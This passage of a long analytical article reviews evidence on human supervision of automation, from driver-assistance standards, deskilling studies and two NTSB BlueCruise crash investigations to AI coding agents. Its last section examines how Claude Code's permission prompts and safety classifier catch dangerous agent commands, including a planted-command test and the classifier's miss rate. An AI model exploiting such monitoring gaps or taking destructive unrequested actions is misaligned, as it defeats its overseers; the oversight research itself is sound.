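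Chinese authorities approved that standard, which covers Level 2 systems, in June 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. About 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have such systems, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* describes the version officials completed in April, which would require cars to continuously detect whether drivers have taken their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Warnings would have to escalate from a prompt to an order to take over immediately. New models would have 13 months to comply after the standard takes effect, and models already approved would have 25. If the final text kept those periods, some cars could go without the changes until early 2029.

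A second standard covers Levels 3 and 4 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, explained it to 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. At Level 3, the car must check that the driver is in the seat and belted in. It must also check at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, at least every 30 seconds to judge whether the driver is fit to take over. These requirements are close to those in Regulation 157. The Chinese fallback is more ambitious because it is meant to stop the car at the roadside, out of traffic, whereas the UN rules let a car stop in its lane.

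Questions of blame are still partly open. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide current to 21 November, lists a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that has nine articles on automated vehicles and that the legislature published for comment in August. In September, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on crashes involving both driver fault and a vehicle defect. The court also confirmed that courts can order manufacturers to hand over complete driving records. That would matter in a case like Xiaomi's, where the public timeline came from the company.

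As of early December 2026, neither technical standard is in force. The Level 2 rules mainly address whether drivers are watching. They could help with the first two steps of a takeover, but an attentive driver who is warned two seconds before reaching a barrier will still struggle with the other five steps.

### Losing the skill

The drivers in these experiments were distracted, but they still knew how to drive. If people lose their skill through disuse, as Bainbridge predicted, more warning will not help them much.

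Airline pilots are a good test because they have flown with capable automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the automation available to them. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

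Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) reached a gloomier conclusion about handling skills in *Flying the Needles*. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. This fits Bainbridge's prediction, though the study compared different groups of pilots and did not follow anyone over time. It also points to lack of practice in general as the cause, since long-haul pilots would land less often even without an autopilot.

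Together, the two studies suggest that handling skills fade somewhat without practice but rarely disappear, and that the ability to understand what is happening may be more fragile. For drivers, this would mean losing less of their steering skill than of their habit of anticipating what other cars will do. Nobody has tested this on people who have used automated cars for years.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. They compared the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before AI was introduced and the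 three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When the 19 doctors worked without AI, their detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They knew from the start of each examination that they would have no AI help, so they didn't have to take over suddenly or under time pressure.

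The study cannot show that lost skill was the cause, because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have affected the results. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients before and after were different people, and adenomas are much more common in some groups than in others. The centres also carried out far more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

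Three months is also a short time for experts to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark one, and searched less actively when it was off. A missed adenoma is equally serious for the patient either way, but a reminder or a few unaided sessions might reverse a change of habit, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

### Records of real handovers

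The best evidence would come from ordinary owners on real roads, months after they bought the car. Cars approved under Regulation 157 already record their interactions with the driver, so much of the data should exist. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to publish every takeover time instead of just the mean and standard deviation, and regulators could ask the same of manufacturers.

Takeover records should count a driver who never responds as a failure, not as missing data. They should give the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of takeover time, along with how hard the driver braked or swerved, how close the car came to a collision and what the fallback did. They should also separate an owner's first takeover from later ones.

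The existing samples are too small to show how rare very slow takeovers are. Under the illustrative distribution, only about three of the manufacturers' 1,143 takeovers would have lasted longer than ten seconds. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one takeover in 10,000 is that slow, researchers would need about 30,000 takeovers with no slow ones. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each issued one takeover request a week would produce 30,000 takeovers in three weeks.

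Measuring loss of skill requires a different study, with a comparison group. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups unaided on the same recorded examinations. A similar trial with drivers would be harder to run, but researchers could at least test how well buyers of automated cars drive manually at the time of purchase and again two years later, and compare them with people who bought cars without automation.

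A takeover request would be a real safeguard if the slowest drivers could safely take back control within about ten seconds, even after months of using the system. Otherwise, safety would depend mostly on the car's automated fallback, which the carmaker would have to build almost as well as for a Level 4 car.

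## Can a supervisor be kept attentive?

A Level 2 car that misses a hazard makes no takeover request. Safety then depends on a driver who may have been watching the road for an hour with almost nothing to do.

### The clock test

Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring rested largely on the psychologist Norman Mackworth's work. During the Second World War, Britain's air force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. In the experiment that Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step per second. The pointer took a double step twelve times in each half-hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time. People missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

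Mackworth also found ways to prevent this decline. Performance held up when people learned after each double step whether they had caught it, and also when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Airports use a version of the first remedy by inserting images of fake weapons into luggage scans, but carmakers cannot test drivers' attention by putting fake obstacles on a motorway.

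Later researchers mostly kept the finding but changed the explanation. Some of the decline occurs because people learn that signals are rare and want stronger evidence before they respond, even if they can see as well as before. Watching is also tiring. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in a 2008 review that vigilance is hard and stressful mental work, so a supervisor who is only watching is not resting. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the decline comes from fatigue and how much from mind-wandering.

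Mackworth's watchers had no machine to rely on, but the people in a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did. They did two tasks by hand while monitoring automation that ran a third. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures. This is mildly encouraging for drivers who only watch the road, but drivers often do other things too.

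### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. It was using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

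The account in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) suggests that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The road was straight and lit, the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, and some of its lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

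The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. A camera on the steering column recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Time |
|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Each of his looks at the screen lasted no more than two seconds, the maximum that American guidelines recommend, but together they took up four of the five seconds. The car had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. From these records, the NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

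Very short glances at the road are of little use to someone who does not expect a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1 per cent of driving scenes contained a hazard. People who saw each scene briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard when they looked up. Drivers who had looked inside for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

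### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise was travelling at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Mach-E swerved round them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Mach-E then ran into the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

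Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. But this time the camera system classed the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. A photograph it took two seconds before the impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone. When its investigators had a man sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

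The driver had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The road layout would have given her about five seconds to see the Elantra at her speed, or nearly eight at the speed limit, though the car that swerved may have blocked part of her view.

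### Why neither car braked

BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control to manage speed. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed for a stationary car even if it had detected one.

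Automatic emergency braking works separately, but Ford's system applies the brakes only when the combined radar and camera data give it high confidence. In Philadelphia, the system registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before the impact, with the lowest possible confidence score. It requested a warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

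In terms of the earlier formula for a person and a machine checking each other, Ford accepted more missed hazards to keep false braking rare. That may be a reasonable choice, but it leaves the driver to watch for stationary vehicles. The 65 mph threshold is not in the owner's manual, and drivers may not learn it from experience, because the car slows for moving traffic at any speed and may slow for stopped cars at lower speeds.

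Many drivers do catch these failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened a deeper investigation of BlueCruise in 2025. It had received a number of complaints from owners who had to brake hard because their cars unexpectedly failed to slow down for a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. We can't use complaints to calculate how often drivers catch these failures, because most people who brake in time probably never report it.

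Better emergency braking would reduce the need for drivers to intervene. From September 2029, an American rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, by day and night. At up to about 90 mph, the brakes must at least activate. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph. This would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

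### Overreliance and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It inferred this from the drivers' behaviour because it could not interview either of them. The inference is plausible, especially in San Antonio, but people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. The NTSB cites stronger evidence from studies on real roads, which found that drivers were more likely to use phones and other devices when Level 2 automation was on.

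Investigators also criticised how Ford had combined its systems. Drivers can switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had done so. An optional form of cruise control follows speed limits, but drivers can set it to exceed them by up to 20 mph. It cannot have been controlling the speed in Philadelphia, where the car was going 27 mph over the 45 mph limit, but even if it had been on, it could have allowed 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

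The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, set tighter speed tolerances, and make its monitoring system detect repeated short glances and phones held in the line of sight. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, along with better crash records. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing such systems, including their maximum speeds.

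Ford pointed out in a statement reported by Shepardson of Reuters that the driver in one of the crashes was impaired by alcohol, and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. It told CarPro that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures. The point about alcohol is fair for the Philadelphia crash, since a drunk driver might well have crashed without BlueCruise, but it does not explain the San Antonio crash, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The point about defects is also fair, but equipment that works as designed can still leave the driver a job that people do badly.

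Alcohol and automation may not be separate causes either. Spotlight PA (2026) reports NTSB members' concern that drivers who have been drinking or using drugs think these systems help them drive. If so, automation could lead some people to drive when they would otherwise have taken a taxi, though nobody has measured how many.

### What a monitor can measure

Carmakers cannot measure attention directly, so they measure signs of it.

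| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel torque | A sensor detects turning force from the driver's hands | A driver who holds the wheel and looks at a phone, or hangs a weight on the rim |
| Head pose | A camera estimates which way the face points | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Gaze | A camera tracks the eyes and estimates what they are looking at | A phone in the line of sight, or a driver who looks at a hazard without responding |

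Torque is the weakest of these signs. Before a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB also investigated, a Tesla driver used Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, for 37 minutes of the trip. The car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

The Mach-E uses a camera to track the driver's head and eyes, and also measures steering torque in the mode that requires hands on the wheel. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the chime comes three seconds later. After that the sound becomes continuous, the car adds a warning the driver can feel, and finally it brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. But a 0.2-second glance at the road normally resets the five-second timer. The driver in San Antonio could therefore have kept dividing his time between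 the screen and the road indefinitely without another alert.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates car safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any thirty. The count resets only after the driver has looked at the road for two full seconds. Under the three-second rule, the last alert in San Antonio would have come two to five seconds earlier, and the driver's brief glances at the road afterwards would not have reset the count. Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

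The Mach-E's camera system does not check for drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from variations in steering, but it works only when the driver is steering, so it is unavailable during automated driving, when boredom is most likely to make people sleepy.

### Eyes on the road

Alerts change what drivers do. In a study of ordinary driving by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month. When they used a system that required hands on the wheel, they received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average. Serious warnings became much less frequent after the first weeks, because drivers learned to respond before the first warning escalated. They were not necessarily paying more attention, since a driver can nudge the wheel at each warning and then go back to a phone.

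The same thing may have happened in both BlueCruise crashes. The driver in San Antonio looked up after each alert, but watched the road only for a few brief moments after the second. In Philadelphia, the car alerted the driver 26 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB suspects that she held her phone where it would not set off another alert. Neither case can show how often alerts work.

A test-track experiment provides better evidence. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking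 at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

This is a serious problem for driver monitoring, because even a perfect gaze tracker would have classified all 21 of those drivers as attentive. But the other 55 did avoid the obstacle, which they could hardly have done while looking at a phone. Keeping people's eyes on the road seems necessary for good supervision, but it is not sufficient.

Drivers' expectations also depend on the design of the car. In an owner survey cited by the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer. In another study, drivers were more engaged with a system that shared the steering and kept less precisely to the centre of the lane. They could feel its imperfections, which discouraged them from relying on it too much. This supports Abbink's case for shared control,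 but carmakers cannot use the method in a hands-free car.

### Matching the automation to the driver

Some researchers think designers can manage the middle ground by adjusting the automation to the driver's condition. In *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* (2025), van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen present ideas from MEDIATOR, a four-year project that the European Commission helped to fund. They accept that the technology pushes people into a role they are bad at. Their answer is to keep assessing whether the driver and the automation are each fit to drive at that moment:

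| | The driver is fit | The driver is unfit |
|---|---|---|
| **The automation is fit** | Either can drive, and the driver chooses | The automation takes over, or offers to |
| **The automation is unfit** | The driver takes over | The car comes to a safe stop |

Fatigue or a text message can make a driver unfit to drive, and heavy rain or worn lane markings can do the same to the automation. The aim is to keep at least one of them fit throughout the journey. If a driver is becoming tired, the car might suggest a coffee break, but preferably it would act sooner, for instance by giving a bored driver something to do. It could also use weather and road data to predict when its sensors will work poorly, and prepare the driver.

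This is more realistic than expecting constant vigilance, but it is hard to apply at Level 2 because a Level 2 car is never fit to drive without a supervisor, so it cannot safely take over from a distracted one. It can only warn the driver, slow down or stop. The scheme also depends on accurate measurements. In Philadelphia, the monitor classed an apparently drunk and distracted driver as attentive, and the automation had not recognised the stationary car ahead. Neither the driver nor the automation was fit to drive, and the car recorded neither problem until the last half-second.

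The idea could be applied more modestly in cases like San Antonio. Ford knew that above 65 mph its cruise control would not respond to stationary vehicles. A car could treat its automation as less fit above that speed, and slow to below 65 mph as the driver's glances away from the road accumulate. The car would then have a better chance of detecting a stopped vehicle, and the driver would have more time to see it. Van Nes and colleagues present their scheme as a conceptual contribution, and trials would have to show whether drivers accept such a car or switch the system off.

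UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, applies a simpler version of this approach to Level 2 systems. As first adopted, it requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver keeps looking away, the car must give a warning within five seconds. It must then escalate the warnings and, if the driver still does not respond, stop. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive can lose access to the system for the rest of the trip. Manufacturers must not give customers the impression that the car drives itself, and must report how safely their systems perform in use.

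Unlike a chime, the lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention. But the five-second limit is the same as Ford's and looser than Euro NCAP's. The regulation also cannot ensure that someone looking at a stopped car will brake for it, and it does not apply in the United States, which has no equivalent federal standard for driver monitoring.

### Comparing strong and weak monitoring

The evidence still lacks crash rates per mile for similar cars with stronger and weaker monitoring. Existing records cannot supply them, because a company that detects more of its crashes looks more dangerous. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the Level 2 crashes reported to NHTSA, largely because its cars report many crashes automatically. Ford, by contrast, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

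Fatal crashes are also too rare to use as a measure. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that drivers reached one billion miles in autumn 2026. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its Level 2 systems by the end of 2025. Even if that count were complete and a billion miles were the right denominator, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 9 fatal crashes per billion miles.

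Suppose stronger monitoring prevents three crashes in ten. To detect this reliably, researchers would need about 150 crashes in the group with weaker monitoring and 105 in the group with stronger monitoring. At three fatal crashes per billion miles, each group would have to drive about 50 billion miles. If researchers instead counted all crashes that set off an airbag, and these happened once every two million miles, 300 million miles per group would be enough. Ford's drivers covered more than three times that distance in five years.

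Carmakers could run the comparison through software updates. A company could give stricter monitoring to a random half of its cars first and to the rest a year later, so that the two groups had the same hardware and similar owners. Researchers should count all the miles those cars drive, including the manual ones, because strict monitoring may annoy some people into switching the automation off. Any crashes they then have or avoid are part of the monitoring's effect.

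The trial would be more useful with a third group whose cars had emergency braking but no partial automation. If the strictly monitored cars crashed less often than those in both other groups, van Nes and colleagues would have good evidence that designers can manage the middle ground. If strict monitoring kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not reduce crashes, the most likely reason would be that drivers see the hazard but wait for the car to brake, as happened on the test track.

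## Do these findings hold for AI agents?

Developers often leave coding agents to edit files, run programs and correct their own errors for many minutes at a time. They supervise the agents by reading what they have done, answering their questions, and approving or refusing their next steps. Agents that fill in web forms or process office paperwork need the same kind of supervision. This work resembles the monitoring that Bainbridge thought close to impossible, although it doesn't involve a moving vehicle.

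That exception is the main reason to doubt that the earlier findings apply. A driver at 130 kilometres per hour cannot pause to think, whereas an agent that asks for permission waits until the user answers. Users can also undo many of its actions, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a file. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions and saw only part of the context, so the figure is rough.

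AI agents may lead to the same failures because users can stop paying attention or lose track of what the agent has done. A user who has approved fifty harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless. A user who returns after forty minutes has to work out what the agent changed and why. An agent that doesn't ask first can also delete a folder before anyone can read the command. In *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) list unsafe handoffs and decisions at machine speed among the things that prevent people from intervening in time. A pause gives users time to intervene, but it doesn't ensure that they read the command or remember what the agent did an hour ago.

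### Five roles for the user

In 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed describing an agent's autonomy by which of five roles it leaves to its user. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts these roles for regulated settings such as public offices. The last column below adds where it can become unclear who decides.

| Role of the user | How the work is divided | Where the decision can become unclear |
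|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user gives each command and the agent carries out one small task | Rarely unclear |
| Collaborator | Both work on the same material, back and forth | Each may assume that the other has checked a passage |
| Consultant | The agent leads the planning and pauses to confirm the direction | The agent may depart from the agreed plan while carrying it out |
| Approver | The agent does the work and asks before consequential actions | Somebody has to decide which actions are consequential |
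| Observer | The agent runs by itself and the user can intervene | The user's silence may mean consent or absence |

The approver's role seems to divide control more clearly than any other except the operator's. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent prepares a complete case file and waits for an official to sign off before writing to the record. But an official who signs without reading the file has left the decision to the agent, much as the Patriot crews left theirs to the missile system.

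Users also change roles within a session. A developer may discuss a plan as a consultant, switch on automatic approval and become an observer, then have to act as an approver when the agent asks a question. If the developer doesn't notice the change, this is a kind of mode confusion. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people working with agents were unsure of their role. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and others hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response.

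### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before every file change and operating system command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also let it run without asking. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was more than 40 per cent.

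Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in users' strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That is plausible, but users who approve every step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step instead. Interruptions may have partly replaced refusals, and users could even have corrected the agent less overall. People also interrupt for different reasons. In about a third of cases they supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of these figures measures how many errors the users missed.

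Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. This proves little on its own, since attentive users would approve just as many if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, which is more telling because it means they evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. But many had stopped looking at individual commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

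Anthropic then ran something close to the planted-failure test that would measure a checker's catch rate, the c in the joint error formula. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI program that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The published totals give this breakdown:

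| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed, where a second checker would have been useful. Letting either of them block a command would therefore have caught only about half a percentage point more of the commands than the classifier did alone.

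The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like Mackworth's vigilance decrement, though the catch rate started far lower than in his experiments.

A permission prompt stays open until the user answers it, so the testers didn't face the time pressure of a driver heading towards a barrier. Most of them still approved the command. Lack of time therefore can't fully explain poor supervision.

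These figures warrant caution. Anthropic sells the classifier and wanted to justify making it the default. The testers were working on somebody else's code, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed their own work, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also gave no figure for f, how often the classifier blocks a harmless command. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption, but these figures don't show how many of the blocks were right.

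Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that people stop reading when they have to click "OK" every few steps, and thinks the classifier is the better solution. But he notes that it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

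Since 14 August 2026, the classifier has been the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This takeover request comes when the agent has repeatedly attempted actions that look dangerous, and the user may have been doing something else for an hour. Users can take as long as they like to catch up on the session, but the prompt experiment gives little reason to be confident that they will.

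### The cost of choosing who decides

Most permission prompts offer only yes or no. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied a choice closer to a real handover, in which people decided at every step how much to delegate. They used a form of chess in which two partners share each move. In one mode, a kind of guidance, the AI named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the player chose the move. In the other, a kind of delegation, the player named the piece and the AI moved it.

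Eight members of a chess club each played a full game with an AI partner of intermediate strength. The researchers analysed 381 choices of mode, of which 133 were switches. A chess engine estimated that the moves after a switch lost the player's side 0.43 of a pawn on average, compared with 0.33 when the player kept the same mode. The direction of the switch made no significant difference.

Switching may not have caused the worse moves. Players switched more often in delicate positions, where any mistake does more damage. The statistical test also treated the 381 turns as independent, although they came from only eight people, so the result is less certain than it appears.

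The interviews are more useful. Players had to judge the board and imagine how the move would turn out under each mode, and the researchers think this extra decision tired them and discouraged them from switching modes. Players preferred to delegate when they had too many options and to keep control when they had something valuable to lose. An AI agent's user faces a similar decision but has no board to look at.

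Nargund and colleagues hope that software could detect when a person wants to switch modes. Their model, which used eye movements, facial expressions and the state of the game, was right 64.7 per cent of the time. But players kept the same mode on about 65 per cent of turns, so always guessing "no switch" would do roughly as well. The comparison is inexact because the researchers scored the model every second rather than once per turn.

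### When one error predicts the next

If deciding at every step is too tiring, users need a rule for when to look more closely. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) propose using recent errors as the signal. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then be misled further by the output of that edit.

They divide errors into two types. In a state error, the agent has a false belief about the project, for example that a piece of software is missing when it is there. In an action error, it attempts something that can't work or isn't allowed, such as opening a file at the wrong address. Their equation gives the rate at which each type occurs:

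current rate of errors = background rate + what remains of the effect of past errors

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(e) + Σⱼ ∫ φᵢⱼ(t − s, e) dNⱼ(s)

Here λᵢ(t) is the expected rate of errors of type i at time t, and μᵢ is the background rate without any past errors. Nⱼ counts the past errors of type j, and s is the time of each one. The function φᵢⱼ is how much an error of type j still adds to the rate of type i after a delay of t − s, and it shrinks as the delay grows. The sum covers both types, so a false belief can make a bad action more likely and vice versa. The effort put into checking is e, which can lower both terms under the model's assumptions.

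As an invented example with a single type of error, suppose an agent normally makes one error every 50 minutes, a rate of 0.02 per minute. Each error adds 0.04 to the rate, and this addition halves every ten minutes. Just after an error, the rate is 0.06, three times the normal rate. If the agent makes no more errors, the rate falls to 0.04 after ten minutes and 0.03 after twenty.

Over time, each error directly causes an average of 0.04 × 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.58, further errors. Those cause more, so one background error leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 2.4, errors in all. If checking halves the number of errors that each error directly causes, the total falls to about 1.4, even though background errors remain as common. Checking soon after an error therefore prevents more errors than the same amount of checking during a quiet spell.

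Yan and colleagues used two sets of records to test whether past errors help predict later ones. AgentLogs contains the activity of coding agents on GitHub. The researchers used 163 sessions from five projects and kept 78, with 52 errors, for testing. ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs in which agents worked under competing goals and constraints. These runs include 9,017 decisions and 270 failures. For each set, the researchers compared a model that included past errors with a similar one that left them out.

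| Records | What the model predicted | Gain from including past errors | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs | When errors happen | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs | When they happen and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A nat is a unit of predictive accuracy based on the natural logarithm. The first gain averages about 0.19 nats across the 52 errors, equivalent to the model giving each error a probability about 21 per cent higher. Recent errors therefore have some predictive value, but a supervisor who relied on them alone would still often be surprised.

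Errors may also cluster because some tasks are hard throughout, without one error causing the next. In that case, the user could still use the signal to decide where to look, but fixing the first error would not prevent the others. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Their error labels are provisional, and they chose the larger test set after some earlier exploration of the models.

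The records do not show what happens when a person takes over. For that, the researchers built a simulation in which control passes between an autonomous AI and a person who works with AI help. The person is more reliable but costs more, checking costs effort, and each handover carries a fee. A learning program decided how hard to check and how urgently to switch. Its score combined the quality of the project with all the costs and risks, and a higher (less negative) score is better:

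| Who was in control | Starting with the AI | Starting with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Control switches, using the timing of past errors | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Control switches, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| The AI throughout | −98.1 | not applicable |
| The person throughout | not applicable | −96.0 |

Switching control based on the history of errors worked better than leaving either party in charge. But when the person started, switching without that history did worse than never switching, so being able to hand control back and forth helps only if something reliable guides it. The right amount of human control also depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started, the person was in control 0.9 per cent of the time if the knock-on effect was half its normal strength, and 73.6 per cent of the time if it was one and a half times normal strength. A higher penalty for handovers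 mostly kept control with whichever party had it first.

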